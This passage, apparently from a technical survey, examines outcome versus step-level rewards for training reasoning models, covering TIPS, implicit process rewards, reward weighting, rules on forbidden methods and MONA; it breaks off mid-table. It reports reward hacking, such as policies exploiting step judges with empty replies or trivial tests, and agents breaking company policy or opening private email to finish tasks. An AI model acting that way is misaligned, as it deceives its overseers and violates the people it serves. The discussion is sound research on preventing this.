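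Yu and colleagues used outcome rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and matrix operations. Scores for the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell in 19 tasks and scores for its sufficiency fell in 17, less than half in each case, so the results don't show that outcome training generally makes reasoning worse. But accuracy can improve without better reasoning. On one matrix task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Another small model, trained on a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

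In many of these tasks, the model probably didn't need to write out its reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with written reasoning, or slightly better. On the other tasks, training with written reasoning did better by an average of 18 percentage points.

The results from small models disprove the claim that outcome rewards always produce reasoning that the model uses and others can follow, but they can't show how often larger models fail in this way. Sufficiency generally improved in a 7-billion-parameter model, although causal importance remained close to zero on some tasks. On the hardest problems in MATH, the 3-billion-parameter model's causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and its sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, as its accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Harder problems may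 require a model to reason in writing, but a more capable model can also solve more problems without doing so. It is unclear which effect is larger as models grow.

Yu and colleagues could add either score to the outcome reward and raise both without losing accuracy. Outcome reward alone doesn't favor a clear solution over a vague one that is equally likely to reach the correct answer.

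## How far step judgments can be recovered from outcomes

Counting outcomes can't distinguish a valid step from an invalid one that leads to correct answers just as often. A model that reads the steps might be able to tell them apart, and rewarding it only for predicting outcomes might be enough to teach it to do so. If so, a trainer could get validity labels without anyone judging the steps.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found early evidence that a model trained on outcomes can learn to judge steps. They trained an outcome reward model to predict, after every step of a solution to a grade-school math problem, whether the final answer would match the answer key. On 913 steps from other solutions, its predictions agreed with people's judgments of the work so far 85% of the time and with the actual outcomes, the kind of label it was trained on, 77% of the time.

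Any good predictor would show some of this gap. If a solution starts well and goes wrong at step 4, the outcome label for step 1 is "wrong". A model given only step 1 can't predict the error, so its best prediction is "right", which matches the human label. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results for final steps alone, where the model has the whole solution. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model to learn than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. They also warned that the finding might be specific to mathematics.

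### Step scores from outcome labels

A later method extracts step scores from outcome training by a mathematical route. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a language model on outcomes so that its score for a whole solution y is

r(y) = β log( π<sub>θ</sub>(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y) )

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(y) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the solution, π<sub>ref</sub>(y) is the probability from a reference model, usually the same model before training, and β is a constant. A solution scores well if training made it more likely. The same ratio for the first t steps gives a running score q<sub>t</sub>, and the score for a step is the change it makes to q<sub>t</sub>. Yuan and colleagues prove that

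q<sub>t</sub> = β log( average of e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> over the reference model's continuations )

This follows from the fact that the trained model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1. The running score is therefore a kind of average over predicted outcomes, similar to a rollout label but computed without rollouts. A larger β moves it toward the ordinary average, and a smaller β moves it toward the score of the best continuation. If two equally likely continuations score 1 and −1, q<sub>t</sub> is 0.43 when β is 1, and 0.97 when β is 0.05, the value used in the experiments. For any β, q<sub>t</sub> measures where a step may lead, not whether it is valid. The formula also holds for a badly trained model, so it doesn't guarantee that the predicted outcomes are accurate.

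The method takes little computation. Yuan and colleagues estimated that rollout labels require about 39 times as much computation as training on outcomes, and adding rollout labels to their outcome data did not further improve answer selection. Later tests gave different results for finding errors.

### How TIPS works

In September 2026, Fan and colleagues introduced a more successful method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision, or TIPS. It trains a model to check solutions in writing:

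1. The trainer gives the model a problem and a finished solution, split into numbered paragraphs.
2. The model writes out its check. It then labels each paragraph valid or invalid and predicts whether the final answer is right.
3. A program compares only that last prediction with the known outcome. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO, applied to several checks of the same solution, makes everything in an above-average check more likely, including the reasoning and the step labels.

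One of the paper's examples asks for 0 raised to the power 5<sup>6431564</sup>. The solution cites the rule that any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, and answers 1. This confuses the base with the exponent, and the right answer is 0. Suppose the model checks this solution four times. In two checks it notices the mistake and predicts that the answer is wrong. In the other two it accepts the rule and predicts that the answer is right. The first two checks earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the first two are 0.5 above the average and the others 0.5 below. Training therefore makes the model more likely to notice such mistakes, although nobody told it which paragraph was wrong.

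When a solution's answer is wrong, a check that objects to a good paragraph and predicts a wrong answer gains as much reward as one that finds the real error. Baseless objections reduce the model's reward only when they lead it to reject sound work. So outcomes discourage unreliable fault-finding on average, but they don't directly penalise a model for blaming the wrong step.

Fan and colleagues used 3,200 solutions with known outcomes, and trained on each just once. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error:

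| Labels used in training | Base model | Written check? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | yes | 60.3 |
| 3,200 outcomes (TIPS) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | yes | 85.2 |
| None | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | yes | 63.8 |
| 3,200 outcomes (TIPS) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | yes | 77.7 |
| 3,200 outcomes (Yuan and colleagues' method) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | no | 26.7 |
| 197,000 outcomes (Yuan and colleagues' method) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | no | 41.5 |
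| Rollouts (SCAN) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | no | 61.7 |
| People (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | no | 56.5 |

The best TIPS model also beat two commercial models that Fan and colleagues prompted as judges, GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), though not o1-mini.

The model trained on human labels, which trails by 29 points, also started from an older base model and scored steps without writing anything, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The comparison doesn't include a Qwen3 model trained on human labels to write checks, so it can't show that training on outcomes works better than training on human labels for judging validity.

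The comparison with Yuan and colleagues' method is better matched, since both methods used the same 3,200 outcomes and the same Instruct model. Most of the 51-point difference probably comes from the reasoning the model writes before giving its labels. When Fan and colleagues had the Instruct model give its labels without reasoning first, TIPS training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model's repeated attempts were almost identical, so there were very few differences for GRPO to use in training.

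The trained Instruct model's explanations were less reliable than its scores suggest. Two annotators reviewed its checks of 60 ProcessBench solutions and found that it located the first error correctly in 47 and also explained the error correctly in 38 of those.

### What the bound guarantees

Fan and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on how much a written check must reveal about the steps. Let Y be the true step labels, D the true outcome and Z the written check. Let R be the model's internal summary of the problem and solution before it writes, and P<sub>e</sub> the probability that its outcome prediction is wrong. Then

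I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H<sub>b</sub>(P<sub>e</sub>) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the check adds about the step labels. H is the remaining uncertainty, and H<sub>b</sub>(P<sub>e</sub>) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P<sub>e</sub>.

Before writing the check, the model's uncertainty about the outcome is H(D | R). Afterwards it can predict the outcome with error P<sub>e</sub>, so by Fano's inequality the remaining uncertainty is at most H<sub>b</sub>(P<sub>e</sub>). The check must therefore have supplied at least H(D | R) − H<sub>b</sub>(P<sub>e</sub>) of information about the outcome. At most H(D | Y, R) of that can be unrelated to the steps, because this is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. The rest must be information about the steps.

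| Term | Large when | Small when |
|---|---|---|
| Verification difficulty, the first term | the model can't tell at a glance whether the answer is right | a shortcut gives the outcome away, or almost all solutions end the same way |
| Outcome error, the second term | training fails to improve the predictions | the model predicts outcomes well |
| Remaining outcome uncertainty, the third term | results depend on luck, on missing steps or on errors that cancel | valid steps nearly always mean a right answer, and invalid ones a wrong answer |

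In the earlier three-step example, the outcome has 0.84 bits of entropy. Suppose the model's only information before it writes the check is that each step is valid with probability 0.9, and suppose it predicts the outcome with 5% error afterwards. The steps determine the outcome here, so the third term is zero and the check must contain at least 0.84 − 0.29 = 0.55 bits about the step labels.

That is a weak guarantee. The bound can't exceed one bit, the most a right-or-wrong outcome can carry, whereas finding the first error in a 20-step solution, or establishing that there is none, takes about 4.4 bits if all 21 possibilities are equally likely. A check consisting only of the words "the answer is wrong" could satisfy the bound, because when steps determine the outcome, a correct verdict on the outcome gives information about the steps. The theorem helps explain why outcome training should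 favour checks related to validity, but it can't explain why the trained model finds the right step so often.

The theorem also requires R to be a partial summary, such as what the model retains after one quick reading. If the model wrote its check from R alone, the check could contain no Shannon information about the steps beyond what R already contains.

### Where the judgments come from

The rest most plausibly came from what the model had already learned. The 3,200 outcome labels carry at most one bit each, or 400 bytes in total, which is about as much as a short paragraph of text. That could be enough to steer a model towards its more reliable ways of checking, but hardly enough to teach it what a valid inference is.

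The untrained models' scores also support this. Before any TIPS training, both models scored above 60, higher than the older model trained on human labels. The Thinking model scored only 52.1 on grade-school problems but 70.1 on harder ones from MATH. It could solve 80% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition, so presumably it knew enough to check grade-school arithmetic but failed to apply that knowledge to the labels. After training, the two scores were 89.5 and 87.7.

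*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that the probability of a response before training strongly affects how easily a model can learn it through reinforcement learning, since training can only reward what the model produces. The paper also finds that rewards can teach nearly absent behaviour if they are dense and correct enough. The TIPS reward is very sparse, since it gives only one yes-or-no result for a long check.

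If outcomes mostly select among existing judgments, models with different habits should respond differently to training on the same outcomes. Fan and colleagues found this with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its F1 for finding errors peaked early and then fell. The other version, which had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, improved at both and kept its gains. The original had apparently learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error.

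Gadetsky and colleagues provide a more direct test by training a step judge without step labels or outcomes. Its F1 averaged about 48 over the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with about 37 for the underlying model judging each solution alone. One policy trained with this judge as the reward showed no signs of reward hacking, while training with a matching judge trained on human labels collapsed within 50 updates. At least some usable knowledge of validity was therefore present before anyone supplied step labels or an answer key.

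Outcome rewards may also have helped to build that knowledge, so "pretraining" may be too narrow a name for its source. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models whose developers relied heavily on such rewards, scored 83.5 and 83.7 on ProcessBench when simply prompted to judge steps. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of QwQ's size, scored 49.3. Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model to solve problems, rewarding only final answers, and it got better at finding errors in other solutions as its own accuracy rose.

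Fan and colleagues got a different result from similar problem-solving training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its F1 fell from 63.8 to 62.8, whereas training in checking raised it to 77.7. The two findings are compatible if solving problems improves a model's judgment early in training but adds little later. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been trained extensively, while Feng and colleagues started from a base model.

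Even strong solvers judge poorly on problems they can't solve. QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its own 64 solutions to one hard competition problem, and only two of them had the right answer.

### Tighter and looser links between steps and results

Outcome training should recover step validity best if solutions succeed exactly when all their steps are valid. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* comes close to testing this. Its method estimates, after each step, the probability that the work so far contains an error, then combines the estimates into a prediction for the whole solution. Using only the highest estimate failed because the model learned to make meaningful predictions only after the last step, when it could read the entire solution. The researchers instead used a weighted average that gives more weight to suspicious steps but some weight to every step.

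With final answers as labels, this reached an F1 of 40.2 using a 7-billion-parameter model and 37.6 using a smaller one, well short of models trained on human labels. A separate experiment used PRM800K's human marks to label each whole solution as good or bad, then hid the marks on individual steps. The best version nearly matched a model trained on every step label. The base model and the solutions had also changed, so cleaner labels may not account for all of the improvement. But one mark per solution can apparently provide much of the benefit of step labels if that mark depends only on whether the steps are valid. Final answers don't meet that condition when there are flawed successes. In TIPS, a check that faults "4 × 15 = 50" in the baker's solution and therefore predicts a wrong answer gets no reward.

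*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* measured what step labels add to outcome labels. Its model estimates the chance that each step introduces an error into valid work and the chance that it repairs an earlier error, so a label on the final result can influence the estimates for every step before it.

| Labels used in training | Choosing answers, accuracy | Finding errors, F1 |
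|---|---|---|
| People's step labels only | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to outcomes made almost no difference to choosing among answers but improved error-finding by nearly 10 points. The step labels came from only a fifth of PRM800K. This model didn't write out its checks, so step labels might add less to TIPS.

Steps and outcomes are less closely linked when a model acts as an agent, for example by searching the web or operating software. An agent can take no wrong step and still fail because it never ran a necessary search. Fan and colleagues trained models on 2,905 agent trajectories and measured how often they identified the first wrong step. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.0% for the Instruct model and from 43.7% to 49.1% for the Thinking model. In mathematics, their F1 scores had risen by 13.9 and 24.9 points, though F1 and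 accuracy aren't strictly comparable. The results also varied widely between tasks. A larger Thinking model gained 17.2 points on one set of assistant tasks and lost 3.2 on questions that require combining several documents.

Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the looser link. The models may also have learned less about judging an agent's actions than about judging algebra, which would fit their lower starting scores. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and both may be right.

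A correct outcome is even weaker evidence of sound reasoning when a model only has to choose which of two responses people would prefer, since a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models rarely combined a right answer with flawed reasoning on 500 MATH problems. On preference questions, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict with a flawed critique 26% of the time, and one 7-billion-parameter judge did so 44% of the time. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that a judge trained on verdicts alone was about as accurate as one also rewarded for giving human-like reasons, but its score for those reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% lower.

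### Which labels outcomes can recover

Training on outcomes can recover validity labels when errors usually make the outcome wrong and the model can already recognize errors reasonably well. Both conditions hold in much of mathematics, where TIPS seriously weakens the case for paying people to label steps in bulk.

Recovering step judgments from outcomes doesn't make validity an outcome-derived label. A TIPS model can distinguish "4 × 15 = 50" from "4 × 15 = 60", even if both solutions have the same outcome, because it takes the lines as input and has learned some arithmetic. A trainer also can't confirm from outcomes alone that the recovery has worked. The decline in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's step judgments was visible only when they were compared with ProcessBench's human labels. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the written checks become shorter.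 This helped in their experiments, but they needed human labels to confirm that.

The hospital's ban on billing records fails the first condition. If predictions are equally accurate with and without the records, knowing who broke the rule does not change the uncertainty about the outcome. The third term of the bound then equals the first, so the bound guarantees no information about rule-breaking. If the records improve accuracy, outcome training could do harm, because a model trained to predict success would learn to treat opening them as a good sign.

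## Labels that express a judgment about acceptable methods

A prediction may be sound even if it relies on forbidden billing records. A hospital that marks that step down is judging the method unacceptable rather than incorrect, unlike a teacher who marks "4 × 15 = 50" wrong. In both cases, a trainer has to decide how much the judgment should count against a good result.

### Three reasons to mark a step down

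An independent label can express at least three judgments about a step: that it is invalid, that it is valid but forbidden (because it is unlawful, unfair, deceptive or outside the model's permissions), or that it is permitted but poorly explained.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to find a time to meet a colleague, Dana. The assistant answers "Thursday at three", and Dana is free then.

| What the assistant did | Judgment |
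|---|---|
| Read last week's calendar by mistake, though Dana happened to be free at the same time this week | invalid |
| Opened Dana's private email and correctly worked out that Thursday afternoon was free | valid but forbidden |
| Checked the shared calendar correctly, but recorded only "looked into it, Thursday works" | permitted but poorly explained |

These judgments require different evidence. A judge can find the first assistant's mistake by checking only the calendar. Faulting the second assistant also requires knowing who may read Dana's email, and the same step would be fine if Dana had agreed to it. Whether the third assistant's note is adequate depends on the reader, since an auditor would want more detail than a close colleague would. A trainer who labels all three "bad step" can't treat a breach of privacy more seriously than a terse note.

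Agents often break rules while completing their tasks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on customer-service tasks, such as changing orders and flight bookings under a company's written policies. They had GPT-5 check the runs for six kinds of failure. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one. For example, Mistral-Large-3 miscalculated refunds, and GPT-5 took actions the policy didn't allow.

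On the retail tasks, counting only clean successes reversed the order of two models. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61% to 27%. The researchers reviewed all 131 flawed successes on the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the judge's findings for each model. That review couldn't reveal violations the judge had missed, and GPT-5 was also judging its own runs.

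Some methods are acceptable for one purpose but not another. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses models that answer science questions by guessing and checking instead of deriving the answer. It conjectures that outcome training encourages this, because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, and an answer found this way earns the same reward as a derived one. Guessing and checking is a reasonable way to solve many equations, so a negative label would express what the questioner wanted, not whether the method is valid.

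### How large the reward has to be

In the earlier two-method example, the shortcut gave the right answer in 90% of runs and the full derivation in 70%. Suppose the trainer prefers the derivation, and adds λ to the reward of every run that uses it, whether or not the answer is right. The average scores are then

shortcut: 0.9  derivation: 0.7 + λ

The derivation scores higher once λ exceeds 0.2. With a smaller λ, the label doesn't change which method is best.

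A policy can also mix the methods. If it uses the derivation in a share q of its runs, its average score is 0.9 + (λ − 0.2)q. The best q is 0 when λ is below 0.2 and 1 when λ is above it, so the best policy switches suddenly as λ rises past 0.2.

A single λ usually has to cover many kinds of problem. Suppose the shortcut's advantage is 0.02 on easy problems and 0.5 on hard ones. With λ at 0.3, the best policy derives answers to the easy problems and takes the shortcut on the hard ones, where a person may most need to see the derivation.

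The calculation identifies the policy with the highest score, but training may not find it. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model is often optimized for the easy one regardless of the weights. Writing something that looks like a derivation may be much easier than getting the answer right. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly found that changing the weights affected when a secondary reward came to dominate training, but not whether it did.

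One remedy is to reward good steps only when the answer is right. *H²R* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, does this because 34.2% of wrong responses would otherwise receive high scores for their reasoning. In the two-method example, the derivation would then receive 0.7 × (1 + λ), so it would be the better method only if λ exceeded about 0.29.

### Tie-breaker, added reward or filter

A trainer can choose how much the label counts relative to success. As a tie-breaker, it matters only when two policies succeed equally often. As an added reward, a better label can make up for a somewhat lower success rate. As a filter, the label rules out a policy that uses unacceptable methods, no matter how often that policy succeeds.

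| Use of the label | Preferred method |
|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | shortcut |
| Added reward, λ below 0.2 | shortcut |
| Added reward, λ above 0.2 | derivation |
| Filter | derivation |

Step rewards that only decide between right answers in single runs can still favor a less accurate method when averaged over many runs. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images and text, rewards good steps only when the answer is right. Leaving aside two smaller terms, a right answer receives 0.25 and good steps add as much as 0.75, so a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one. But if the shortcut, which is right 90% of the time, received nothing for its steps, and the derivation, which is right 70% of the time, received full marks, the shortcut would average 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and the derivation 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

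Filtering single runs also leaves a gap, because it doesn't deter a model from trying a forbidden method when it would probably fail otherwise. *SAIL-RL* (2025), for example, multiplies the scores for a model's answer, its reasoning and its decision about whether to reason at all, so a zero for any of them cancels the main reward. A lucky guess then earns no main reward, the same as an honest failure.

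Now add a policy that starts with the derivation and uses the shortcut whenever it gets stuck. Suppose it detects every failed derivation, and the shortcut then works 90% of the time.

| Policy | Right | Acceptable method | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Derivation | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Derivation, then shortcut if stuck | 97% | 70% | 70% |

A tie-breaker between policies would select the new one, because it is right most often. With an added reward, λ would have to exceed 0.9 for the pure derivation to score highest. If the trainer rewards only runs that are both right and acceptable, the last two policies tie. The policy that sometimes cheats would then score higher if the judge missed even 5% of the shortcuts. The trainer could prevent this by scoring a detected violation below an honest failure, and with that judge a penalty of 0.05 would be enough.

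No fixed penalty can give a rule priority in every case. Suppose another policy is right 97% of the time and breaks the rule once in a million runs. The pure derivation beats it only if the penalty exceeds 270,000, and a rarer violation would require a larger penalty. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the general condition as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unacceptable outcome makes an option worse than every safe one. A single number can't represent such preferences; they require two, with the second considered only when the first is tied. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves the related result that almost no tasks in several broad classes, including those with multiple objectives, fit the usual form of reward.

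Absolute priority is probably too strict for language models, which give almost every continuation at least a tiny probability. Trainers would rank policies by minute differences in the chance of a violation and would rarely compare their success. They could more practically set a limit, such as one violation in 10,000 runs, and maximise success within it. However, Shakerinava and colleagues show that the best policies under such limits lack some convenient properties that absolute priority preserves.

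### Adding up step scores

Trainers must also decide how to combine the labels within a run. Emadi considers a solution with 100 steps, each valid with probability 0.99 independently of the others. It has 99 valid steps on average, but the probability that all 100 are valid is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Suppose another policy writes a perfect solution half the time and makes four invalid steps the other half. Adding up the labels can therefore favour a different policy than requiring every step to be valid.

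| Policy | Average valid steps | Every step valid |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 99 | 37% |
| Errors concentrated in half the runs | 98 | 50% |

The sum of the labels favours scattered errors, while the product favours concentrated ones, since it is 1 only if every label is 1. For a proof, the product is closer to what a reader wants. The same is true of many rules about methods; for example, 99 lawful payments don't make up for a fraudulent one.

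However, the product is harder to learn from. If each of H steps is valid with probability p, a small improvement in p raises the sum in proportion to H, but raises the chance of a fully valid solution in proportion to H × p<sup>H−1</sup>. With 100 steps and p at 0.95, p<sup>H−1</sup> is about 0.006, so the learning signal is roughly 160 times weaker. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as the model improves.

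In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used its scores to train models to solve mathematics problems. When they summed the scores, training collapsed by about training step 25. The policy learned to write high-scoring steps about how to approach a problem without solving it. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training.

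Training was much more stable when the worst step determined the score. This table gives average accuracy on the five tests with that method:

| Base model | Step scores only | Outcomes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combined runs' results are impressive because they used answer keys for only a tenth of the problems. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the five-point advantage over outcomes alone shrinks to less than one point without one competition set, AMC 2023. Even with worst-step scoring, the policy trained only on step scores eventually learned to exploit those scores by giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether the steps behind right answers became more valid.

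### A comparison on grade-school problems

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026) reports accuracy and reasoning quality separately. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with five different mixtures of step and outcome rewards, keeping the other settings the same. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for much longer solutions. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and checked whether the whole written solution was valid on 45.

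| Reward | Right answers | Valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

The step reward alone produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid solutions. According to the abstract, it led to more valid steps, but the results show the opposite. Even the untrained model did better on this measure, at 56%. The model trained only on the step reward also wrote the longest solutions, which often contradicted themselves. Because the reward was averaged over steps, a solution could earn most of it even if a contradiction made the whole solution invalid.

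A small outcome reward may have corrected this, because the 90/10 mixture had nearly the same accuracy and the most valid solutions. But each figure comes from a single training run, and 22% of 45 problems is only 10 solutions. The step reward was a poor measure of validity, because a sound calculation that wasn't in the reference solution earned nothing. It also partly rewarded right answers, since the last calculation in a solution usually gives the answer. The experiment is better evidence that accuracy and validity can move in opposite directions than that a particular mixture is best.

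### Using step scores only when every answer fails

When all of a group's attempts fail, outcomes give GRPO no training signal, so *VeriGate* ranks steps using a process reward model. Each step's score includes the scores of the steps after it. If any attempt succeeds, training uses only outcomes.

The researchers trained 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on MATH and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the average accuracies:

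| Reward | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate without the outcome condition | 21.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the average gains are about 3.0 and 1.6. Without the outcome condition, the smaller model was less accurate than when trained on outcomes alone. Replacing the condition with a weighted outcome reward added to every step gave no consistent improvement.

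The poor result for the product of step scores doesn't contradict Emadi's argument. Emadi multiplies true validity labels, whereas this experiment multiplied a model's estimates. The policy learned to exploit those estimates by writing long, orderly solutions that scored well but reached wrong answers.

The evidence on reasoning quality is weaker. It comes from scoring solutions with two process reward models, the one used in training and a separate one trained on Math-Shepherd.

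| Reward | Model used in training | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores only | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The policy trained on the product had apparently learned to get high scores from one particular judge. VeriGate did better with the separate judge, but the comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on outcomes, so it can't show that VeriGate improved reasoning over ordinary training. Fewer than 2% of the scored solutions had correct answers. The separate judge was also trained on rollout labels, so its scores are weak evidence of validity.

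VeriGate would do little to discourage a successful shortcut, whatever its step scores measured, because it uses those scores only when every attempt in a group fails. If a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, all eight attempts in a group would fail about once in 100 million groups. The design is sensible for a trainer who trusts the outcome measure, but not for one who wants to forbid a method that raises it.

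### Other attempts to reward steps

Step rewards have also helped outside mathematics. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a data-analysis agent with a reward that gave equal weight to outcomes and average step scores. Its accuracy was 78.7% on one set of tasks and 64.8% on another, both higher than with outcomes alone. The judge that scored the steps could run code to check them, and gave half marks for errors the agent could correct. Those half marks therefore depend on both whether a step is valid and whether the agent can recover from it. Qiu and colleagues didn't separately test whether the trained agent's steps were sounder.

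*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many step rewards its researchers tried was effective, across three model sizes and two datasets. The rewards were based on language-model judges, checks of intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty. A reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra could be unsuitable for logic. A label that is informative in principle may therefore still be a poor training reward.

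In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used step scores to select training examples rather than as a reward. They kept right answers with high-scoring steps and wrong answers with low-scoring ones. This improved final answers and the quality of intermediate reasoning. Selecting examples this way doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will avoid a forbidden method.

### Could a complete outcome measure include the rules?

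Someone might object that these conflicts arise only because the outcome measure is incomplete. If reading Dana's email is bad, a complete measure should count that harm, and the best outcome would then exclude reading it.

A trainer could detect some violations by measuring more outcomes. In Cao and colleagues' customer-service tasks, an agent can misstate a company's policy and still leave the booking database correct. A trainer who also measured what the customer believed afterwards would catch the deception. A longer follow-up might likewise show that a privacy breach had damaged Dana's trust.

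But Dana may never find out, and the breach may have no measurable effect. To count it, the trainer would have to examine the run and see that the assistant opened the email. The score would then depend on a judgment of that step, so it would no longer be an outcome reward in the sense used here. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make a similar point about mathematics in *Checking the Checkers*. The designer chooses what the reward should reflect, and if it should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

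A trainer can fold such judgments into one score for the whole run and may not need to label every step. But someone still has to decide that private email is off limits and how much a breach should lower the score. If they decide that no amount of success could make up for a breach, Shakerinava and colleagues' result implies that even a complete measure would need more than one number.

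## Approval given before the consequences are known

*Foresight approval* is a judge's rating of a proposed step, made without seeing what the step led to. For example, if an assistant looking for a time to meet Dana proposed opening Dana's private email, the judge could give that step a low rating before the assistant took it. But if the trainer also rewards the step for the successful meeting that follows, the assistant may still learn to open the email.

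The phrase "process supervision" conflates two choices a trainer makes. The first is whether to rate a step by a judge's view of it or by the outcomes of rollouts. The second is whether to credit the step with rewards for later steps as well.

| Source of the rating | Later rewards also count | Only the step's own rating counts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of rollouts | opening the email gains from a high rating and from the successful meeting | opening the email gains from a high rating |
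| A judge's view of the step | the low rating competes with the reward for the meeting | the low rating decides |

Training on step scores often counts later rewards toward a step's credit. In the worst-step method from Cheng and colleagues, for example, a step's credit is the lowest score among that step and all the steps after it. An early step can therefore get more credit by leading to later steps that score well.

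### How MONA trains a step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA*, a method developed at Google DeepMind that uses foresight approval and cuts off later rewards. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training is myopic because it adjusts each step using only that step's own reward, while the approval is non-myopic because the judge considers how useful the step is likely to be later.

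Let r<sub>t</sub> be the immediate reward for step t, A<sub>t</sub> the foresight approval, and T the last step. Leaving aside any discount on later rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning with step ratings chooses step t to maximise the average of

(r<sub>t</sub> + A<sub>t</sub>) + (r<sub>t+1</sub> + A<sub>t+1</sub>) + … + (r<sub>T</sub> + A<sub>T</sub>)

MONA keeps only the first bracket:

r<sub>t</sub> + A<sub>t</sub>

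Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its final reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. A judge slightly prefers thorough tests to trivial ones.

| First step | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary training's score | MONA's score for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

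Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they gain 0.3 later and lose only 0.1 in approval. A trainer could fix this by giving approval more than three times its present weight, but the trainer would need to know roughly how much the trivial tests gain. With MONA, the judge only has to rate thorough tests higher than trivial ones.

Farquhar and colleagues call the trivial tests part of a *multi-step reward hack*, an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to get the high reward. The model gets no extra reward for the trivial tests until it writes a program that exploits them.

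They also prove that when a model trained with MONA chooses a step, it has an incentive to influence only that step's immediate result, reward and approval. Under ordinary training, it also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. The proof uses a diagram of causes and effects. Training creates an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from the model's choice, through that thing, to a reward that training maximises. MONA does not maximise later rewards, so no such path runs through later events.

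The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model could take the first step of a hack because that step happened to earn high approval, and then exploit the result. It could also have learned long-term aims from other parts of its training.

### The same ratings under two kinds of training

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. Both methods received the same supervision, so the comparison isolates the effect of using later rewards to train earlier actions.

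| Task | Model | Steps per run | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
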